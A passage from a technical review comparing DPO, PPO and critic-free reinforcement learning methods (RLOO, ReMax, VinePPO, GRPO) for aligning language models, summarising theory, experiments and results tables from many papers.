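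Their example has three responses and a policy with one weight $\theta$, whose probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$ for A, $e^{-\theta}$ for B and 1 for C. Raising A relative to C therefore lowers B. The best response is B, but nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO increases $\theta$ to fit those comparisons and makes B rarer. With $\beta=1$ the outcome is:

| Response | True reward | Reference model | After DPO | After KL-regularized training on the true reward |
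|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Expected reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

A separate reward model that can score each response independently would learn the true differences, because even a small share of unlimited data is enough to estimate B's reward relative to the others. Reinforcement learning would then set the policy's single weight to maximize reward. DPO instead sets that weight to fit the comparisons, so its result depends on which pairs people compared. Gopalan and colleagues proposed AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the implied rewards can fit the comparisons without pushing the policy in the wrong direction.

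A policy with one weight is an extreme case, and a language model with billions of weights can represent much more. But *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates errors caused by a limited network from errors caused by the form that DPO imposes on preferences, and concludes that a larger network won't necessarily remove the second kind.

PPO's reward model can also be too limited, especially when it is much smaller than the policy, as it was for the largest InstructGPT model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes limits on both networks and finds that either approach can perform better, depending on which network is too limited. Gopalan and colleagues' example therefore disproves a general guarantee for DPO, but it doesn't establish that PPO is usually better.

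### Responses outside the dataset

Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability and the dataset compares only A with B. Consider two policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Policy 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Both policies make A twice as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. But Policy 2 almost always gives a response that nobody has judged. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that IPO has the same weakness, because infinitely many policies minimize its loss when a response is missing from the data.

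PPO would treat these policies differently. It would sample C from Policy 2, score it with the reward model and apply the KL penalty for making it so likely. DPO's loss also includes a reference model, but it compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's only on the stored responses.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) formalized this as a separation between DPO and online reinforcement learning. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which a policy makes any response more likely than the reference model does, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Training then falls short of the best possible objective by at most a constant multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For DPO, $C$ must cover every possible policy, but for online reinforcement learning it need only cover policies within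 a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy there. If the reference model gives some response zero probability, DPO can have a small error on the data and still end up infinitely far from the reference model.

A language model never gives a response zero probability, so $C$ is always finite, but it can be extremely large for long responses. The guarantee for online training has weaknesses too. It assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, and a policy with a moderate KL divergence can still make a few responses far more likely. The reward model is also trained on the same comparisons as DPO. If it scores response C too highly, PPO will sample C and then make it more likely, much as happened in the summarization runs with a weak KL penalty. Online sampling reveals which responses the policy is starting to produce, but the reward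 model still has to score them correctly.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one give a loss of 0.60, and so do −4 and −6. In the second case, the preferred response has fallen to 1.8% of its original probability, and the lost probability has gone to responses that don't appear in the pair.

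Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement and produced it by training models on a single prompt that needed a one-word answer. When they trained Meta's Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average, though most of the lost probability went to variants such as a lowercase "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely.

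Displacement occurs mainly when the two responses in a training pair are similar. "No" and "Never" have much in common inside the network, and the shared part cancels when training raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. The remaining update follows the direction that separates the two words, which need not favor a negative answer. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues could predict which training pairs would cause the most displacement from the similarity of the network's internal representations.

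The effect can make a model less safe. Using DPO to train an instruction-following version of Llama-3-8B to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses from the data prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. Switching to IPO doesn't remove the problem, since the one-word experiments also showed displacement with IPO.

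A fall in the preferred response's probability can also be a good sign. Song and colleagues described three responses whose features lie on a line. Only the worst and the middle one are in the data, but a policy that learns to prefer the middle one to the worst also makes the best one more likely. If training makes the middle response 7.4 times as likely as the worst, the probabilities go from one third each to about 0.87 for the best, 0.12 for the middle and 0.02 for the worst. The middle response, which is the preferred one in the dataset, becomes less likely because probability has moved to the best one. A trainer can't tell this outcome from a fall in refusals by looking at the loss, and has to read or score new responses.

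*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the related objection that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favors the rejected response. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, the true rewards differ by 0.3 and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy shifts the odds toward the preferred response by a factor of $e^3\approx20$, which leaves the rejected response five times as likely. The paper treats this as a difference between DPO and RLHF, but the same policy is optimal for the KL-regularized objective, so PPO would also optimize toward it. The example is better evidence that a poor reference model needs a smaller $\beta$. At 0.05, the factor would be about 400, and the preferred response would be more likely than the rejected one. The paper instead adds a constraint that makes the policy favor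 the preferred response.

### Why the same optimum can give different results

Even if all the assumptions held, a shared optimum would mean only that DPO and PPO reach the same policy given unlimited data and perfect optimization. Song and colleagues observe that the usual equivalence argument requires the policy's log-ratios to match the true reward for every response. Supervised learning can at best make them accurate on average over responses like those in the data. Two methods that use the same comparisons can make different errors on other responses.

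PPO's extra stage looks wasteful, because neither passing the data through a reward model nor sampling from the policy can add information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations for why two-stage training still tends to perform better. The best-supported one is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO has to learn the policy directly from the same comparisons, without that restriction.

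Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which the true reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few of many possible features. In that case, a separate reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to find a useful reward. Swamy and colleagues expect a separate reward model to have an advantage only where judging a response is easier than writing one, so the advantage should shrink on tasks where the two are about equally hard.

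PPO and DPO usually don't reach their optima. Ziegler and colleagues' PPO runs stopped well short of the best achievable reward. When DPO is trained with one label per pair, the KL penalty can fail to constrain the exact optimum, so a successful run may depend on stopping before reaching it.

### DPO with fresh samples

Several of these objections concern the fixed dataset, which DPO's loss doesn't require. In online or iterative DPO, the current policy generates two or more responses to each prompt, and a person or a model picks the best one. The trainer then applies the DPO loss to the new pairs and samples again. If the policy starts to produce responses like C in the coverage example, they appear in the next batch and are judged.

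Theory supports this change. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) cites two online variants whose total shortfall from the best policy grows only with about the square root of the number of rounds. Running 100 times as many rounds therefore reduces the average shortfall per round about tenfold. One of the variants deliberately explores unfamiliar responses. Shi and colleagues also found that online DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and RLHF when the policy and the reward model share the same limitations.

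Song and colleagues proposed a compromise that needs no new labels, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and samples new responses only to measure and penalize the KL divergence. In summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO lowered the KL divergence from DPO's 69 to 49 and raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44% to 50.5%.

Online DPO brings back some of the work that DPO had removed. The trainer has to generate responses during training, as in PPO, and a reward model or another language model usually labels them because people are slow and expensive. Online DPO still avoids PPO's critic and clipped loss.

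## How DPO compared with PPO, and who switched

DPO beat PPO in the first published comparison, in 2023. PPO won the most detailed comparisons of 2024, but by then many developers had already switched to DPO. The results conflict partly because PPO's performance varies widely with implementation. They are also hard to interpret because PPO differs from offline DPO in three ways at once: it trains on fresh samples from the current policy, has a separate reward model, and uses a different optimizer.

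### The DPO paper's own tests

*Direct Preference Optimization* reports tests on three tasks. In one, GPT-2 Large had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labeled the training pairs, so Rafailov and colleagues could plot reward against KL divergence, much as Ziegler and colleagues had done in 2019. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score.

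A flawed reward model can't explain that last result, so the gap must come from how well each method optimized. This fits the 2019 finding that PPO optimized slowly on a similar task. But the task also suited offline training, since the stored pairs were the starting model's own continuations and their labels contained no noise from human labelers.

For summarization, both methods started from the same 6-billion-parameter model and used the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

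The four-point gap between DPO and PPO is weak evidence that either is better, because both could probably have scored higher. Huang and colleagues later reached nearly 80% on Reddit posts with a slightly larger PPO policy, although their judge was GPT-3.5. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning offline DPO on the same task and got much higher scores than the original paper.

The dialogue test didn't include a PPO run, so it gives no direct evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO model that the trlX library's developers had trained on Anthropic's data, but they found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. They instead compared DPO with best-of-n sampling, using the best of 128 answers from a supervised model as a "rough proxy for PPO-level performance", and DPO did about as well or better. In WebGPT, the best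 of 64 answers had clearly beaten PPO, so the proxy may have been harder to beat than PPO.

### What tuning did for PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO led in academic tests when ChatGPT and Claude had come from PPO. They started by improving PPO. On APPS, a set of programming problems, they trained a 34-billion-parameter model with a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved, with each row adding a change to the one above it:

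| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + normalized advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as its starting model, while the full version more than doubled the number of competition problems solved. Three settings could therefore determine whether a paper reported that PPO fails or excels. The same changes made little difference on Anthropic's dialogue data, because basic PPO was already far ahead of supervised fine-tuning there.

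Xu and colleagues compared this version of PPO with DPO. On the dialogue data, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. They also compared PPO with iterative DPO, in which a reward model labeled the new responses. PPO's lead was smaller there, 36% to 28%.

The largest gap came on CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems. The model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them with the public tests and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for supervised fine-tuning and 16.4% for AlphaCode, a larger DeepMind system. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%. Offline DPO solved none, and its model wrote many meaningless code fragments.

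A score of zero looks like a failed training run, and the data are a likely cause. The DPO pairs consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, whereas PPO learned from programs its own policy had written. Xu and colleagues' safety experiments support this explanation. A general instruction-following model trained with offline DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO, but gave much less helpful answers than PPO did.

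Stale data can't so easily explain why iterative DPO failed on code. On APPS, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% of introductory problems after iterative DPO, fewer than after supervised fine-tuning. But the policy wrote only five programs per problem, and when all five failed, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so the preferred programs for the hardest problems often came from outside the policy. Xu and colleagues also tuned PPO on these coding tasks but studied how to improve DPO mainly on the safety data. PPO did not always help, since the 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.0% of introductory problems before PPO and 29.4% after it.

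### The algorithm against the data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues measured how much the algorithm matters compared with the other choices in preference training. Their starting model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, averaged 56.8 across 11 tests of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the worst to the best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
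| From DPO to PPO on the best dataset | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| From a 13- to a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with PPO | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Adding math and coding prompts to PPO with the larger reward model | 62.8 to 62.4 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets used to compare them, by 0.7 points on average. Both methods used the same preference data and started from the same model, so this is a fairer test than the one in the DPO paper. The difference is statistically significant but much smaller than the 9.5-point gap between the best and worst datasets, so a team with time to improve only one thing would have gained more from improving its data than its algorithm.

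PPO's lead also varied by skill. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, on which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe on average.

PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody has compared responses. When Ivison and colleagues used only prompts from a set of grade-school math problems and the larger reward model, accuracy on such problems rose from 46% to 62%. But with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the larger reward model, adding math and coding prompts lowered PPO's average score from 65.8 to 58.9, below both DPO's 64.1 and the supervised model's 61.3.

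### Fresh samples with the loss held fixed

The comparisons of PPO with offline DPO change the samples, the reward and the optimizer together. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same loss for offline and online training. They chose IPO, which is similar to DPO but uses a squared-error loss. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgment and trained the offline policies on stored pairs labeled by that model. For the online policies, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label fresh samples.

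At the same KL divergence, online training generally produced better responses on all four datasets, and its best policies also outperformed the best offline ones. The researchers tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so any advantage from extra tuning would have gone to offline training.

They then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This barely helped on most of the datasets. The new policy saw the same responses with the same labels, so neither the variety of the responses nor the source of the labels can explain the gap. But it didn't see them in their original order, in which each pair resembled what the policy was producing at the time. Shuffling the pairs only a little did no harm. Training on stored responses from a finished online policy didn't close the gap either, even though they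 were much better than the original responses.

Swamy and colleagues ran a similar test with DPO on summarization. They sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with the same settings as offline DPO. This gave better results than offline DPO for the same number of gradient steps. A round of this training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new human labels.

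Swamy and colleagues disagreed with Tang and colleagues about the reason, because a reward model's labels on fresh samples can't add information about what people want. They pointed instead to the quality of the reward model, which predicted preferences on held-out comparisons better than the reward implied by a DPO policy did. But better labels alone were not enough in their experiments. When the stored pairs already came from the starting policy and had GPT-4o's labels, training on new samples from that policy with the reward model's labels gave about the same result as offline DPO. A further round on samples from the improved policy did help. The reward model seems to have been useful mainly because it could judge responses that no person had seen.

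### Online DPO as a test of the optimizer

If PPO's lead came from its optimizer, DPO should stay behind even with fresh samples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, came closest to testing this. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in two settings: math problems, where a program checked the answers, and general instructions, where an existing reward model scored the responses. They ran offline DPO, online DPO, GRPO, and an intermediate version of DPO that generated samples from a copy of the policy updated only every few steps.

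| Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Offline and online DPO took their labels from the same source here, so fresh samples alone explain the gap between them. In math, a program, not a learned reward model, checked the answers. Such a program supplies new information with every sample, so Swamy and colleagues' puzzle doesn't arise. Online DPO and GRPO used equally fresh samples but different losses, and they performed about equally.

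The main comparisons differ in what they change:

| Comparison | Samples | Source of labels | Optimizer | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and offline DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | differ | differs | differs | DPO |
| PPO and offline DPO, Xu and colleagues | differ | differs | differs | PPO |
| PPO and offline DPO, Ivison and colleagues | differ | differs | differs | PPO, slightly |
| Online and offline IPO, Tang and colleagues | differ | differs | same | online |
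| Online and offline DPO, Swamy and colleagues | differ | differs | same | online |
| Online and offline DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues | differ | same | same | online |
| GRPO and online DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues | same | same | differs | about equal |

Training on fresh samples is therefore the best-supported explanation for PPO's lead over offline DPO. A separate reward model helps by scoring those samples when no program can check them. The evidence that the optimizer itself matters comes mostly from Xu and colleagues' coding results, but the iterative DPO they tested differed from PPO in more than its loss.

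GRPO is an imperfect substitute for PPO in this argument because it has no critic. Lanchantin and colleagues also used each batch for a single update, so the clipped loss had no effect. Their result shows that DPO's loss can match a simple policy gradient on an 8-billion-parameter model. None of these studies compares online DPO with critic-based PPO using equally fresh samples, the same reward and similar tuning.

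### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies haven't settled which method is better. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested them on news articles. When supervised fine-tuning covered both kinds of text, DPO's news summaries beat the references 68.5% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and 66.9% with OLMo 3 7B, compared with 58.1% and 42.9% for PPO's.

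These are large leads for DPO, but the PPO runs may have barely changed the policy. In the same study's safety test on cybercrime questions, OLMo gave acceptable answers 36.6% of the time after PPO, compared with 35.9% for the pretrained model. The data again mattered more than the algorithm. Supervised training on news summaries written by a larger model reached 83.4% with Llama, well above DPO and PPO trained on the Reddit comparisons.

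*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports much smaller differences. With SmolLM-3B, PPO averaged 4.94 over eight kinds of task and DPO averaged 4.70, while the model without either averaged 4.84. With Llama 3.2 3B, DPO led by 6.45 to 6.23. A third model scored almost the same with either method. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they don't favor either algorithm.

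### Why developers switched

DPO spread before most of these comparisons existed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* names three well-regarded models from late 2023 that used it: Hugging Face's Zephyr, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 and Mistral's Mixtral-Instruct. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute published their methods, so others could copy them, much as they had earlier copied OpenAI's settings for PPO.

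Lambert considers DPO's most important effect to be that it lowered the barrier to entry. DPO takes less computation than PPO, and developers find it easier to write from scratch and get working. SLiC-HF, Google's similar method, came out earlier but did not catch on.

A group without a reinforcement learning system could run DPO much like supervised fine-tuning. To use PPO, it had to build or adapt a system that generates, scores and trains in turn, then find settings that worked. Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO made a coding model far worse, and the PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues downloaded was no better than an untuned one. DPO could therefore win in practice, even though PPO did better when experts ran it, because most users compared DPO with the PPO they could run themselves, which was rarely as well tuned as the PPO in the 2024 papers.

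This doesn't explain Meta's decision, since Meta had already used PPO for Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that the company also explored PPO for the new models but found that DPO needed less computation at large scale and performed better. DPO's performance advantage was greatest on tests of instruction following such as IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response obeys instructions on matters such as length or format. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, training it takes about 6,500 GB of memory, and a PPO critic of the same size would need as much again.

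Meta's preference for DPO conflicts less with the 2024 comparisons than it first appears to. The company mainly used its newest preference data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. Those responses were closer to what the current policy would write than the responses in an old public dataset, so DPO got part of the benefit of online training. Ivison and colleagues also found that IFEval scores fell with longer PPO training, even as scores from a language-model judge kept rising. An overtrained PPO run would therefore look worst on the kind of test that Meta singled out.

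DPO also had stability problems. Meta left formatting tokens out of the loss to stabilize training, and took a further step to keep preferred responses from becoming less likely. Lanchantin and colleagues saw frequent, sudden failures in their DPO runs, which they reduced by changing an Adam optimizer setting. But these are problems in a single training loop, whereas a failed PPO run may be due to the reward model, the critic, the sampling or the policy update.

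### DPO in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues described DPO and GRPO as the standard methods for aligning language models, with DPO popular for open-ended tasks and GRPO for reasoning. This division is partly habit, since their experiments showed that online DPO also works on tasks whose answers can be checked. In one run, a model trained with online DPO on math problems and general instructions together scored 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval, about as well as models trained on each separately.

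Online DPO has some practical advantages over GRPO. It needs only two responses per prompt in each training step, which saves memory. It also still worked when the generator was several steps out of date, so a trainer can produce many responses in parallel without waiting for the latest weights. But it lacks much of the simplicity that made developers choose DPO in 2023.

Smaller projects still choose offline DPO for its simplicity. *StatLLaMA* (2026) describes a language model specialized in statistics. Its developers first tried GRPO, but they found it very sensitive to its settings and to the mix of training data, and it often improved one skill while weakening another. They switched to DPO for much the same reasons that others had given for leaving PPO.

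## The argument for removing the critic

Some researchers who found PPO too computationally demanding kept online reinforcement learning and dropped only the critic. They still sampled responses from the current policy and scored them, but computed the baseline from the rewards of other responses. They gave four reasons: gradients from a pretrained policy are not too noisy, a whole response can count as one action because the reward comes only at the end, critics predict poorly from partial responses, and a few extra samples per prompt provide a baseline with little added computation.

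### Noise in a pretrained policy

A critic is meant to reduce noise in the gradient. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that this matters less for language models than for the robots and games for which OpenAI designed PPO. REINFORCE had often failed on text, but mostly with policies that started from random or weak weights. A pretrained policy puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each position, so its samples vary much less than the size of the vocabulary suggests.

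"Back to Basics" tested whether the critic was useful by varying $\lambda$, the GAE setting that controls how much PPO relies on it. Higher values rely less on the critic but make the advantage estimates noisier. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and Anthropic's dialogue data, reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell steadily at 0.95, 0.5 and 0. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it either improved results slightly or made no difference.

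An inaccurate critic could also explain the result for $\lambda$, because it makes a low $\lambda$ harmful however noisy the gradient is. The experiment shows that the critic's bias did more harm than the noise it removed would have done. This justifies $\lambda=1$ but doesn't show that the noise was small.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *ReMax* that noise could still harm training. When they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline, the gradients were very noisy and the policy performed poorly. They attributed this to differences in rewards between prompts. In one small batch from a 7-billion-parameter model, rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, and the spread was still about 16 points after a full pass over the data. Without a baseline, training reinforces even the bad responses to a prompt that tends to earn high rewards.

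The REINFORCE runs in *Back to Basics* went better, but they subtracted a running average of all past rewards, which centers the rewards overall without removing the differences between prompts. If responses to one prompt average 5 and responses to another average −5, the running average could be 0, and training would still make almost every response to the first prompt more likely and almost every response to the second less likely. Using a separate baseline for each prompt fixes this, and it doesn't require a critic.

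These experiments also used short responses, averaging about 47 tokens in the REINFORCE run on dialogue with Llama. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum of uncorrelated terms, one per token. If the terms are similar in size, the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the length, so it is about ten times as large for 5,000 tokens as for 50. The fact that the noise was tolerable in short chat answers is therefore only weak evidence that it would be tolerable in long chains of reasoning.

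### A response as a single action

According to Li and colleagues, a critic is useful when the environment is random, so that the same action can lead to different outcomes, or when simulation is slow and a prediction saves the time needed to play an episode to its end. Neither applies to a chatbot, because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token, and a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters finishes a response in seconds. The reward model also gives only one score, at the end, so the problem is close to a single decision. Lambert says many implementations treat it as one.

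Doing so adds no bias, since it only means using the same baseline for every token.

Ahmadian and colleagues removed parts of PPO step by step to see whether the results got worse. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's response over the one in the dataset. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
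|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | critic, with GAE | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient, no clipping, $\lambda=1$ | critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | the other response | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | the other three | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | none | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

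The second and third rows are the best evidence against the critic, because a large trained network that estimated a separate baseline for each token did no better than a single running average.

The PPO results are less convincing. On dialogue with Llama, the PPO policy's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four responses and 104 for DPO, which suggests the run went wrong. PPO can also do much better on summaries. Huang and colleagues' PPO policy of the same size won about as often as RLOO did in *Back to Basics*, though with a different judge. *Back to Basics* therefore makes a better case that the critic was unnecessary than that PPO is inferior. It also used GPT-4 instead of human judges and did not study how far each method exploited the reward model.

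The objection to treating a response as one action is that some tokens matter far more than others, even if the reward comes only at the end. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem before and after each step of its solution. Most steps barely changed it. In one solution, a single step supplied the key insight, and the model always succeeded after it. Rewarding the whole response reinforces that step no more than the routine ones. The rewards and penalties for routine steps cancel out over many samples, but they add noise until then.

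VinePPO keeps PPO's clipped loss but replaces the critic with fresh samples. The policy writes nine new continuations from the end of each step, and the share that reach the correct answer is the estimated value at that point. A step's advantage is the change in estimated value from its start to its end. This is easy with text because a trainer can restart from any point by feeding the partial response back to the model.

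Kazemnejad and colleagues trained VinePPO with the settings of a carefully tuned PPO run, changing only the value estimates. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Its training steps took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and twice as long with the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one.

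Every method trained on 64 responses per question, but VinePPO also sampled continuations, so its lead over GRPO and RLOO partly reflects extra sampling. Its lead over PPO in elapsed time is stronger evidence, because that measure includes the time spent on the extra sampling. Assigning credit to individual steps does seem to help on multi-step problems, but VinePPO does this without a trained critic.

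### How accurately critics predict

*VinePPO* also contains the most direct measurement of a critic's accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step of the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH and treated their success rate as the true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that rate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to at most 65% during training, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70% to 90% of the time. The critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and vice versa.

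The critic did even worse at ranking possible next steps, the comparison that matters most for the policy. For most of training, it picked the best of five steps from the same point barely more often than chance (20%). Its errors also grew toward the end of a solution. The researchers suspected that it had memorized typical openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that follows.

Sampling error limits what the accuracy figures can show. When the true chance of success is one half, the success rate over 256 samples has a standard error of 0.03, so even a perfect critic would fall within the 0.05 tolerance only about 89% of the time. With nine samples the standard error is 0.17, which is too large to measure that chance to within 0.05. VinePPO's high score therefore implies that success or failure was already nearly certain at most steps, where its estimates are most accurate.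 The ranking test is stronger evidence because it depends less on the tolerance.

The critic looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in outcomes. But it could do this largely by separating easy problems from hard ones, while an advantage depends on the much smaller change in the predicted chance of success from one step to the next. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55 and each prediction is off by 0.1, the estimated change can easily have the wrong sign.

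*DeepSeekMath* had already noted that it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the last one. But these measurements concern critics trained in the ordinary way, and a better one may be possible. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) starts the critic from a reward model trained to score partial responses coherently. That critic was accurate from the first step, while one started from an ordinary reward model needed about 25 steps with the policy frozen to catch up. When a frozen copy of the network served as both reward model and critic, peak memory fell by 27% and the time per step by 19%. Much of the extra memory and time a critic requires thus comes from training it alongside the policy, and trainers can avoid that without giving up the critic's predictions.

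### Baselines from extra responses

ReMax gets its baseline from one extra response per prompt. The policy generates one response by sampling as usual and another by always choosing the most probable token. The advantage is the reward of the sampled response minus the reward of the second. The second response depends on the prompt and the policy but not on the sampled response, so its reward is a valid baseline, and it adapts as the policy improves. The main training loop takes six lines of code, and ReMax drops four of PPO's settings: the clipping range, $\lambda$, the critic's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch.

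Li and colleagues found that their method used about 46% less memory than PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model and trained about 1.6 times as fast. An earlier version of the paper breaks down the training time on four 80 GB GPUs. Offloading moves part of the training state to ordinary computer memory, which saves GPU memory but takes time.

| Method | Responses per batch | Generation | Weight updates | One pass over 45,000 samples |
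|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no offloading | out of memory | – | – | – |
| PPO, with offloading | 120 | 5.1 s | 52.9 s | 6.0 hours |
| ReMax, with offloading | 160 | 10.6 s | 25.8 s | 2.8 hours |
| ReMax, no offloading | 104 | 9.3 s | 10.9 s | 2.4 hours |

ReMax spent twice as long as PPO on generation because of its extra response, but generation was such a small part of the process that this added little to the total time. Both methods reached a reward of 5.13 on the dialogue data. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4 picked ReMax's answers over PPO's 64% of the time. ReMax's answers on the dialogue data were longer, averaging 178 tokens to PPO's 132, so length may partly explain this result.

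RLOO uses its samples more efficiently, because every response serves both as training data and as part of the baseline for the others. With $k$ responses to a prompt and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that leaving out the response's own reward keeps the estimate unbiased. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with training only on the best of the sampled responses, a method similar to one Meta had used for Llama 2. On the held-out prompts, RLOO with two responses per prompt matched or exceeded the reward of that method with four. RLOO was also less affected when they added noise to the rewards, since noise can easily change which response ranks first.

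### GRPO and a group of four responses

GRPO appeared in *DeepSeekMath* in the same month as *Back to Basics*, February 2024. For each prompt, the policy from before the update writes a group of $G$ responses. GRPO maximizes

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,d_{i,t}\Big)\right],$$

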